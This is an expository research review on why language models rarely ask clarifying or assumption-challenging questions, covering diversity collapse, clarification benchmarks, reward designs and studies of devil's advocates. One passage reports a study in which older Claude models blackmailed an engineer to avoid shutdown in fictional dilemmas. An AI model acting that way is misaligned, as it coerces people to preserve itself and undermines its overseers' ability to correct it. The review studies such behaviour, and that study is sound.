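*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asks models for single words, so it doesn't need to measure how similar longer answers are. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named. When asked for any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. For 20 of the categories, psychologists had already recorded the first answer that people gave. In those categories, the most common answer accounted for an average of 69 percent of the models' replies and 36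 percent of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004, so a broader group would probably have varied more.

Consulting several models may not help much either. When a model avoided the most common answer, it usually gave the same second choice as the others. Mustard, for example, made up 91 percent of the condiment answers other than ketchup. On this test, 22 of the 25 models whose reasoning Parikh could switch off gave more conventional answers with it on.

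Still, developers' choices matter. DeepSeek v3.2 was the third most unusual model in the census, while its predecessor v3-0324, built on the same base model, was fairly conventional. Much of the difference was in how widely v3.2 sampled, and the gap narrowed when Parikh asked for each model's most likely answers.

### Where in training the variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy after each training stage. They generated 16 replies to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The developers first trained the Think version to imitate 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models. They started the Instruct version from that point and trained it on examples from a wider range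 of sources. A third group of models skipped both imitation and preference training. The table gives average changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Imitating examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93 |

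Imitation reduced diversity the most in both versions that used it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this more to narrow data than to imitation itself, because Instruct regained a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity when it trained on broader examples. Olmo's reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, yet it slightly increased Think's diversity, so collapse at that stage isn't inevitable in practice. On a set of school mathematics problems, however, the same stage reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's.

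Parikh found a similar pattern in a larger Olmo model. The census's most common answers made up 23 percent of the base model's replies, 54 percent after imitation training and 57 percent at the end of training. Some of this change came from the model learning to answer requests. But among the popular answers, the base model already gave the census favourite the highest probability in 68 percent of categories, the same share as after imitation training. Training seems to have made existing favourites more dominant.

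In these models, most of the variety disappeared before preference training began, which counts against the theory that raters' taste for familiar text is the main cause. That taste might still influence which examples developers choose for imitation. The early loss of variety also fits the earlier finding by Shaikh and colleagues that Llama's clarifying questions fell most when it learned from examples.

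Some of the lost variety was worth losing. On one set of programming tasks, only 38 percent of the decline came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from fewer mistakes. On a set that tested precise instructions, correct answers becoming more alike accounted for 83 percent. In creative writing, both finished versions produced much more uniform stories than the base model, but a model judge preferred their stories more than 97 percent of the time.

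### Whether an instruction brings the variety back

If post-training only changed what models say by default, the pump company could work around this by adding "question our assumptions" to its request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether such instructions keep working as training becomes more one-sided. They took everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained copies of three models to favour one side.

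The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also got worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. To find out why, the researchers described a point of view and asked the models which of the two answers matched it. The models increasingly failed this test too, so most of the failures seemed to come from an inability to recognise the other side's answer, and a small share from refusal.

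The researchers reversed the damage by giving Llama 3.1 a little training on the matching questions alone, which raised its ability to follow either side from near zero to over 90 percent. The model mostly kept its trained preference when nobody specified a side. These experiments used a deliberately lopsided signal that no commercial developer would use, so they show what strong pressure can do, not how far current assistants have declined. If asking questions worked the same way, a heavily trained model told to challenge the vendor request might not recognise which challenge was appropriate.

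Telling ordinary models to be unusual has had mixed results. In an earlier version of the census, Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit. They named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44 percent of the answers were durian and 34 percent were rambutan. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images. The most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the replies they could classify, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Models asked for an unexpected question may well keep giving the same few questions.

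One experiment found this narrowing in the questions a model asks. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask users about their preferences. The trained model readily asked questions, but it put the same three, in the same order, to eight users with very different preferences, including a doctor, an artist and an instrument maker.

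### Ways to widen the range

The easiest remedy is to ask for several replies at once. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, the user asks the model to list possible replies with a probability for each. This works around a weakness described in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). When the researchers asked for a random choice among equally likely options, more than 94 percent of calls returned the same one. The probabilities may be unnecessary, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for many answers, or slightly worse. With up to 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 84 percent of the possible answers with verbalized sampling and 90 percent with the plain request.

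Developers can also change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good but unlikely replies enough that they should become as common as good likely ones. They report more diversity with no loss of quality. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the share of attempts in the current group that reached the same outcome, so rare successes count for more. They tested this on puzzles with many valid explanations. The share of those explanations that the trained model could find rose from 16 to 44 percent for cause-and-effect puzzles, from 32 to 90 percent for three-dimensional shapes, and from about 10 to 61 percent for logical rules.

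If one reply in a group of 64 asked who reads the manual, this method could multiply its reward by up to 64, although the researchers cap the increase to keep training stable. But the grader would first have to reward the question, and the vendor request, unlike the puzzles, doesn't come with a complete list of valid explanations.

Dierking and colleagues propose letting developers specify how often each perspective should appear. Their training objective penalises deviations from that target without changing the relative frequency of replies within each perspective. A moderate penalty produces frequencies between the target and what reward training alone would produce. For example, if reward training alone would leave questions in 0.3 percent of replies and the target is 10 percent, weighting the two equally in their formula gives about 1.8 percent. In two small experiments on cultural values,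 a version of this method moved the views the model expressed closer to the target.

Post-training doesn't always make models too narrow. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two model replies to the same prompt match, then divided that by the rate for two human answers. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people. On opinion surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models they started with had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of solutions, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than the human programmers.

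Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. This is good evidence that imitation doesn't have to narrow what a model says if the examples are varied enough. But matching human variety may be the wrong goal for naive questions, because a model trained to match a typical product team would learn to ask about the manual as rarely as the team does.

### From narrow answers to missing dissent

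None of this shows that models with less varied replies lack doubts. The clearest measurements come from choices like naming a tree, where "oak" is a fine answer and an objection would help no one. Replies can also be worded alike and still disagree. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to check whether pairs of replies contradicted each other. On a set of contested questions about values, Think's replies still contradicted each other more than they agreed, even though their wording had converged. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real range of views or just inconsistency. Instruct's replies had become more uniform in both wording and position.

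Variety can also be worthless. The most unusual model in Parikh's census was Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. He checked 22 of the answers that only Phi-4 had given, and 15 were valid. Most of the other seven didn't belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather. A model that asked the product team about the manual's typeface, the colour of the pump and the history of translation would score well for diversity, but its questions wouldn't help the team.

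Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a context, and for naive questions the relevant context is the whole range of requests. A good colleague who received the vendor request 50 times might ask every time who reads the manual. Measured on that request alone, the colleague's questions would show no variety. The colleague would visibly differ from the questioner that gave eight users the same three questions only on other requests, where the colleague would ask something else or, if nothing was missing, simply answer.

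## The case that asking is a skill that can be trained

A colleague who asks about the manual, but doesn't interrupt when nothing is missing, is judging whether an answer would help enough to justify the interruption. Decision theory has a rule for making this judgment, and many researchers think developers can train models to follow it.

### The ask-or-guess rule

A model should ask when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the cost of the question. If its answer is right with probability p, an error costs L and a question costs c, it should ask when

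(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a model loses 10 points for an error and 1 point for asking a question. It should ask when it is less than 90 percent sure of its answer, because guessing would then lose more than 1 point on average. At 60 percent, for example, the expected loss from guessing is 0.4 × 10, or 4 points. At 95 percent it is only 0.5 points, so the model should answer.

This version assumes that the reply will settle the matter. If the reply would raise the model's chance of being right only from 60 to 65 percent, the question saves 0.5 and isn't worth asking. So the model has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong and find a question whose answer would reduce that chance enough to justify asking.

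Under this rule, the model at the pump company has a strong reason to ask. Suppose the translation costs $20,000 and is wasted if nobody reads the manual. Even a 5 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $1,000, while the question takes someone a minute to answer. But the model has to estimate the probability itself. A model that has never considered whether customers read the manual in effect treats the risk as zero, so applying the rule will never lead it to ask.

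### How often models ask, and how late

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked something important. They then built a test, VagueBench, by removing information from complete requests. For example, a request to summarize an article in five points about its economic implications becomes "Help me work on this article".

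GPT-5.4 asked a question on 10.8 percent of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 8.4 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3.6 percent. Newer models have replaced all three, but small and large models did about equally badly, so scale alone had not fixed the problem. Telling a model to ask helped only crudely, because it also prompted questions about complete requests. With such an instruction, the open model Qwen3.5-27B asked a question on roughly 47 percent of the vaguest requests and roughly 43 percent of the complete ones.

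Agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, vary more. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three agents a tool for asking the user questions and office tasks that were each missing a piece of information. Across 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh because every task had something missing, although agents could sometimes succeed without it.

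The agents also asked late. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through its work on average, and Claude asked halfway through. To measure the effect of these delays, the researchers removed the asking tool and supplied the missing information at fixed points. On a set of short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 80 percent of tasks when they had the full request from the start, and on 40 percent when nobody clarified it. Clarifying the goal a tenth of the way through raised the success rate from 40 to 78 percent. Clarifying it 30 percent of the way through raised the rate to only 50 percent, and by 70 percent of the way through, clarification no longer helped. Telling an agent which data to use stayed useful longer, until about halfway.

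Some of these results come from only a few tasks, but the pattern makes sense because every later step depends on the goal. "Who reads the manual?" is a question about the goal, so an agent should ask it before comparing the vendors.

### Judging a question by its answer

Ordinary preference training has trouble rewarding questions because raters choose between replies before they can see whether a question helped. Two methods from 2024 addressed this by taking later turns into account. STaR-GATE, by Andukuri and colleagues, had a model question a simulated user, then trained it on the questions that made a good final response more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated the next turns of the conversation so that a preference between two replies could depend on what followed each one.

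Most later methods also judge a question by what its answer makes possible. In *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a small student model tries several questions on a stronger teacher model, which may give guidance but not the solution. After each reply, the student attempts the original problem again. Training then favours the questions that led to the most successes, without people judging what makes a question good. On school mathematics problems, this raised the share the student could solve in five tries by up to 54.7 percentage points over other ways of questioning the teacher. The researchers had picked problems that the teacher could solve and the student mostly couldn't, so useful help was always available.

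In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) reward a model for the quality of its question instead of the outcome. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write about 25,000 conversations in which a user makes an ambiguous request, such as a restaurant booking that leaves out an important detail. During reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for correctly placing its reasoning and its question to the user between separate pairs of markers, plus a score from a judging model for how relevant, clear and specific the question is.

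The trained model completed 46.2 percent of its test tasks, up from 25.6 percent before training. Its conversations also fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8, because one good question could prevent several rounds of confusion. A simpler method, preference training on pairs of conversations with the same goal, reached 45.7 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. In each pair, the agent asked and succeeded in one conversation, and didn't ask and failed in the other. Most of the benefit seems to come from showing the model what happens when it fails to ask. SpeakRL also has no penalty for needless questions, and Acikgoz and colleagues warn that this could lead to long or repetitive questioning in other settings.

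### Separating when to ask from what to ask

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) give the two abilities separate rewards. Their method, CIGAsk, trains models to answer questions about tables and passages. In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can answer or ask a question, and if it asks, a simulated user who knows which year is meant replies.

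The first reward, called counterfactual information gain, measures how much the user's reply helped. A frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted:

gain = ln P(correct answer with the reply) − ln P(correct answer without it)

Suppose the frozen model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.3 without the reply. If the model asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the user answers 2019, the probability might rise to 0.9. The gain is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If it asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user repeats the request, the probability stays at 0.3 and the gain is zero. The method multiplies the gain by 0.3 before adding it to the reward, and caps it in both directions.

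This reward can't teach a model to ask if it never tries asking, so the second reward, the asymmetric ambiguity bonus, pushes it to ask in the right places. The bonus depends on a dataset label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear.

| Request | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus is asymmetric because answering a clear request earns none. If q is the chance that a request is ambiguous, asking earns 0.3 × (2q − 1) on average and answering earns −0.3 × q. Going by this bonus alone, the model should ask whenever q is above one third. If answering a clear request earned +0.3, the threshold would be one half, so the asymmetry encourages the model to ask more often.

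The researchers then removed each reward in turn. All four versions in the table also earned a reward for a correct final answer. The answer score measures word overlap between the final answer and the right one, with a maximum of 1.

| Version of the 7B model | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous (%) | Asked when clear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
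| Ambiguity bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7 | 3.5 |

Rewarding only correct answers produced a model that hardly ever asked questions, even though asking would have improved its answers. The bonus made the model ask, and the information gain made its questions more useful. When the version with only the bonus asked a question, its final answers averaged 0.70, compared with 0.77 for the full method.

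The full method still asks too many unnecessary questions. About 16 percent of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask a question on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and roughly 218 of the 840 clear ones. Its precision, the share of its questions that were needed, is therefore about 39 percent, compared with about 47 percent with the bonus alone. When most requests are complete, even a modest rate of false alarms can account for most of the questions a user sees.

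Freezing the copy that did the scoring also mattered. When the researchers let the model in training measure its own information gain, it asked about only 23 percent of ambiguous requests and its answer score fell to 0.607. When a model scores its own questions, the scoring changes as the model learns. Each result comes from a single training run, though, so small differences between the versions may not mean much.

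DialogGRPO, the training method that accompanies VagueBench, is designed for conversations that need several questions. Before training, an outside model maps out many possible conversations. Each point on the map is a set of facts the assistant has learned so far, and several candidate questions lead on from it. A question earns credit for the facts it reveals immediately and for how well the conversations that follow it turn out. Training favours questions that score above the alternatives at the same point.

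After this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in response to 88 to 91 percent of vague requests and only 5.2 percent of complete ones. This is good evidence that a model can learn to ask more without asking about every request. The habit transferred only partly to other material. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions with several valid readings, the trained model asked in response to 16.3 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1 percent.

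Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a separate coding agent. To find out which information matters most, they first removed details from bug reports. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent, and missing error messages seemed to hurt it most. They then rewarded the small model for asking about valuable information that a user could plausibly supply. "What does the error message say?" meets both criteria, whereas few users could describe the internal state of a cache. The small model's questions raised the agent's success rate to 36.8 percent, matching the result with GPT-5's questions, but it asked 3.0 questions per task while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

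### HiL-Bench and its planted gaps

HiL-Bench, introduced in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), is the broadest test of this skill in agents. It has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. Human experts planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. Of these gaps, 42 percent are missing facts that the task requires, such as how fast a pit stop must be to count as "quick"; 36 percent are ambiguous requests; and 22 percent are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

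Under the rules the experts followed, each gap had to be realistic, prevent a correct solution, have a single exact answer, and be impossible to guess or look up. Models without help had to fail at least 95 percent of the time, while at least one model with all the answers had to succeed on close to 90 percent.

Most of the gaps only become visible once the agent starts working. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the description of a database task, it found 11 percent of the gaps. When it also had access to the database, it found 61 percent. This complicates the advice to ask early, because an agent can question the goal at once but may discover the other gaps only as it works.

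Agents ask through a tool connected to another model that holds the list of gaps and answers. If a question targets a gap on the list, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns the words "irrelevant question". The researchers then compute two figures:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

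Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. For example, an agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 8 percent, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5 percent.

The following results are from the paper's main comparison. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in three attempts. All figures are percentages.

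| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Ask-F1 | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |

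The large fall in pass rates makes the models look worse at asking than they are. An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, so one that finds each of four gaps 60 percent of the time will find all four in about 13 percent of attempts. Ask-F1 is a better measure of the skill, and the models' scores on it also leave plenty of room for improvement.

Models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and tended to build confidently on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

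Newer models have improved unevenly. In a longer list of results from the same researchers, GPT-5.5 passed 32 percent of the software tasks, compared with 1 percent for GPT-5.4, and its Ask-F1 on those tasks was 48, up from 36. It passed 27 percent of the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15 percent of the software tasks and 39 percent of the database tasks, the same database result as Opus 4.6. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best agents can do in December 2026.

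Trinh and colleagues then tried to train the skill. They rewarded Qwen3 32B, a much weaker open model, with 0.3 points for each question that found a gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also earned points equal to the share of gaps it had found. They trained it on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 new ones.

Precision, recall and pass rates all improved. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, although the gains were smaller than with direct training. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve by itself, rather than learning tricks for one domain.

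That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the experiment supports. Both kinds of task use the same asking tool, and every task contains at least three gaps, so a model could improve on both by learning that there is always something to ask. The reward also encourages this. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 plus another 0.25 at the end, while a miss loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a gap is above about 15 percent. The test has no tasks where the right number of questions is zero, though a good colleague meets many of those. VagueBench does include complete requests, so DialogGRPO's low rate of needless questions is a useful complement.

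### A training run that unlearned its second question

Reinforcement learning can also remove good questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) turned the ask-or-guess rule into a reward and tested several training methods with it. In their shopping conversations, a customer might ask about "that jacket" when several are on display. The assistant can ask up to three questions about features such as brand, price or position before it names an item. A correct answer adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two jackets left, guessing scores zero on average, while asking one question and then answering correctly scores 0.9.

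Without extra training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 52 percent of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 74 percent of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as to add the item to the cart. After the researchers trained it to imitate an ideal questioner, it asked the right number of questions in 98 percent of cases.

Next they continued training this nearly perfect model with GRPO. In one of five runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end of that run, it answered after a single question in 84 percent of the cases that needed two or more. Such cases are rare, so the average reward fell only from 0.938 to 0.881, and a developer watching only the average might have missed the change.

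The reward clearly favoured the second question, so the incentives don't explain the failure. One likely reason is that this form of GRPO gives every step of a conversation the same credit, so a useful question gets no more credit than a redundant one in the same conversation. Another is that two thirds of the training conversations needed no question and only about 1 percent needed three. Naive questions would be rarer still in ordinary work, so they might be particularly easy to lose in training.

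The researchers avoided the problem with a different design. They froze the language model, had it draft both a question and an answer at each turn, and trained a small separate component to choose between them. All five runs reached a reward of 0.940. In practice, the component learned to keep asking while more than one item remained possible. This rule is sensible for jackets, where the system lists every possibility, but there is no such list of what could be wrong with a plan to translate a manual.

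### Teaching a disposition

All of these methods reward questions in a particular kind of task. Developers could instead try to train a questioning character and hope that it shows up in every task. Researchers haven't tested this for naive questions, but they have tested when other traits spread beyond the tasks used in training.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example replies also explained the values behind the choice, it fell to about 3 percent.

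A less obvious dataset worked better. In it, the assistant gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. Training on this dataset improved behaviour as much as the best training on test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on a separate, broader audit of behaviour, where training on the test-like cases had helped little. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent.

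Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

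Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment with documents about aligned and misaligned AIs. The effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and they did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

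These findings are hard to reconcile fully because the teams used different models, documents and tests, but they suggest ways to train a model to ask questions. Training only on HiL-Bench tasks may produce a model that asks well only on those tasks. Training on conversations in which the assistant advises people on when to voice a doubt at work, and explains why, might generalize more widely. A convincing test would use requests that look nothing like the training conversations.

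### The answer somebody already has

The methods that reward particular questions work only if somebody knows where the gap is and a simulated user or teacher has the answer. CIGAsk needs a label for each ambiguous request and a simulator that has the user's intended meaning. DialogGRPO starts from complete requests and hides parts of them. HiL-Bench keeps a list of gaps. This limit matters more for naive questions than for clarifying ones, because nobody lists an assumption that everyone involved takes for granted, such as that customers read the manual.

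If experts turned the pump company's request into a HiL-Bench task, they would probably remove the target languages or the budget. An agent that asked for the languages would get an answer and earn 0.3 points, but asking whether anyone reads the manual would get the reply "irrelevant question" and lose it 0.1. Vijayvargiya and colleagues similarly count a question as answerable only if the full version of the bug report contains the answer, so "Does anyone use this feature?" would usually fail.

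Counterfactual information gain rewards questions that make the expected answer more likely. A good naive question may show that the expected answer is a mistake, so this reward could penalize it even if the simulated user could answer it. Suppose the dataset lists the cheaper vendor as correct. A question about price makes that answer more likely and earns a reward. If the model instead asks who reads the manual and learns that nobody does, it becomes less likely to recommend either vendor, so the gain is negative.

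*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) removes the need for human labels. The method puts each request to several different models, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. It is zero when all the models agree and 0.50 when four out of five agree, just above the threshold of 0.45 at which the method counts a request as needing clarification. A reasoning model also judges whether the request is missing anything essential, and another model settles disagreements between the two checks.

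This works when models resolve an ambiguity differently. If some choose the cheaper vendor and others the faster one, the disagreement shows that the team should state its priorities. But if every model assumes that the manual is worth translating, there is no disagreement to measure, and the method fails in the same case as the Bayesian truth serum. The second check might still catch the assumption if the reasoning model doesn't share it.

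The method might also reject a naive question because it picks the question that most reduces disagreement among the models. Before anyone asks whether people read the manual, all the models might recommend the same translation vendor. If the answer is that nobody does, one model might then suggest a picture guide, another a video and a third dropping the project. Disagreement has increased, so the question gets a negative score for information gain, even though it saved the company from paying for a useless translation.

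Developers could plant false premises that everyone on a project shares, perhaps by rewriting the records of projects that failed because nobody had checked something basic. They would also need plenty of projects with sound premises, so that training didn't reward needless challenges. The model would learn from oversights that somebody eventually noticed, and it would still be unclear whether the habit extended to ones that nobody has noticed.

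## The case for assigning dissent by role or prompt

A team can tell a model to question what everyone assumes instead of training it to do so. The pump company could add a line to its request, such as "argue against our plan before you answer", or run a second model whose only task is to object to the first one's recommendation. By this argument, dissent, meaning stating a view that differs from the user's or the group's, doesn't have to be part of a model's character, because a prompt or a separate agent can supply it on demand.

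Assigning dissent by role or prompt takes little work, because nobody has to label gaps or design a reward. It also removes one reason people keep quiet, the fear of looking foolish or disloyal, because everyone expects a person in the role to object.

In 1587, the Catholic Church began to have a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The term now covers any person or model assigned to argue against the prevailing view, regardless of what they believe. A critic has the broader job of finding faults, and a red team tries to defeat a plan as an opponent would. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the minority view. The main objection to assigned roles is that people discount an argument when they know nobody believes it.

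### Assigned and authentic dissenters

Nemeth began her first experiment on assigned dissent in 1998. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Every participant favoured a low sum. The experimenters had written all the messages that each participant seemed to receive from the other three. Two of these supposed colleagues agreed with the participant. In some groups the third argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and used the same arguments in both cases.

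Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the position they already held. Arguing with the devil's advocate seems mainly to have given them practice in defending that position.

The advocate may have failed because nobody knew what she really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by comparing a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate. Participants either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that she agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. In every condition, an accomplice typed the same scripted comments over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem.

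Only the groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and their solutions were also more creative. The kind of devil's advocate made no difference in the other groups, even when everyone knew that she believed the position she argued. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat a role-player differently because they can't change the mind of someone playing a part.

The sincere dissenters were following a script too, so their advantage depended on what participants believed about them. A company could presumably get the same benefit by passing off a model's objection as a colleague's, but it would have to deceive its staff. Nemeth also counted thoughts and solutions but did not check whether groups reached better decisions.

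*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his co-authors, compared real disagreement with the scripted disagreement of a devil's advocate. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, and in others one member favoured a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups usually seek out information that supports the option they favour, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than the devil's advocate did. Confidence explained an important part of the effect, presumably because a colleague who truly disagrees makes the others less sure of themselves.

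Real disagreement also seems to help groups find facts their members hold separately. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups a hidden profile to solve. Groups whose members all began with the same inferior choice hardly ever solved it.

An assigned critic can still be useful. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, cited by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. The role can also supplement real disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008) found that groups were less likely to keep putting money into a losing course of action when they had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate.

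Schwenk's comparison is more relevant to naive questions. If everyone on the product team assumes that customers read the manual, the team has no authentic dissenter to invite, so it can choose only between an assigned critic and no critic.

### Models that object to people

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with a language model in the role. They asked 350 people in 120 groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone, saw a separate prediction program's recommendation, and then discussed the case with the group. The researchers had deliberately trained the program on skewed data, so it was often wrong about one kind of defendant.

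Most groups also had a devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5. It objected either to the program's recommendation or to the view most members started with. It either asked three critical questions at the start and then stayed out of the discussion, or kept replying to what people said.

Of these four versions, only the one that kept arguing against the program made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was about 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because even if none of the versions worked, four independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value this low about 17 percent of the time.

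The versions that argued against the group's own majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments were not convincing enough, or that they lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate challenged the majority than when it challenged the program. People may find it easier to hear that a program is wrong than that they are. The result is discouraging for naive questions, because the pump company's own staff hold the assumption that needs questioning.

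The groups that argued most were also the most accurate, but their members gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate.

A critic that always objects can also talk people out of good decisions. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared a program that recommends an answer, one that only analyses the case, and one that plays devil's advocate. The devil's advocate made people less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. The program that only analysed the case reduced both kinds of mistake when the AI performed poorly.

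### When the model speaks for a junior colleague

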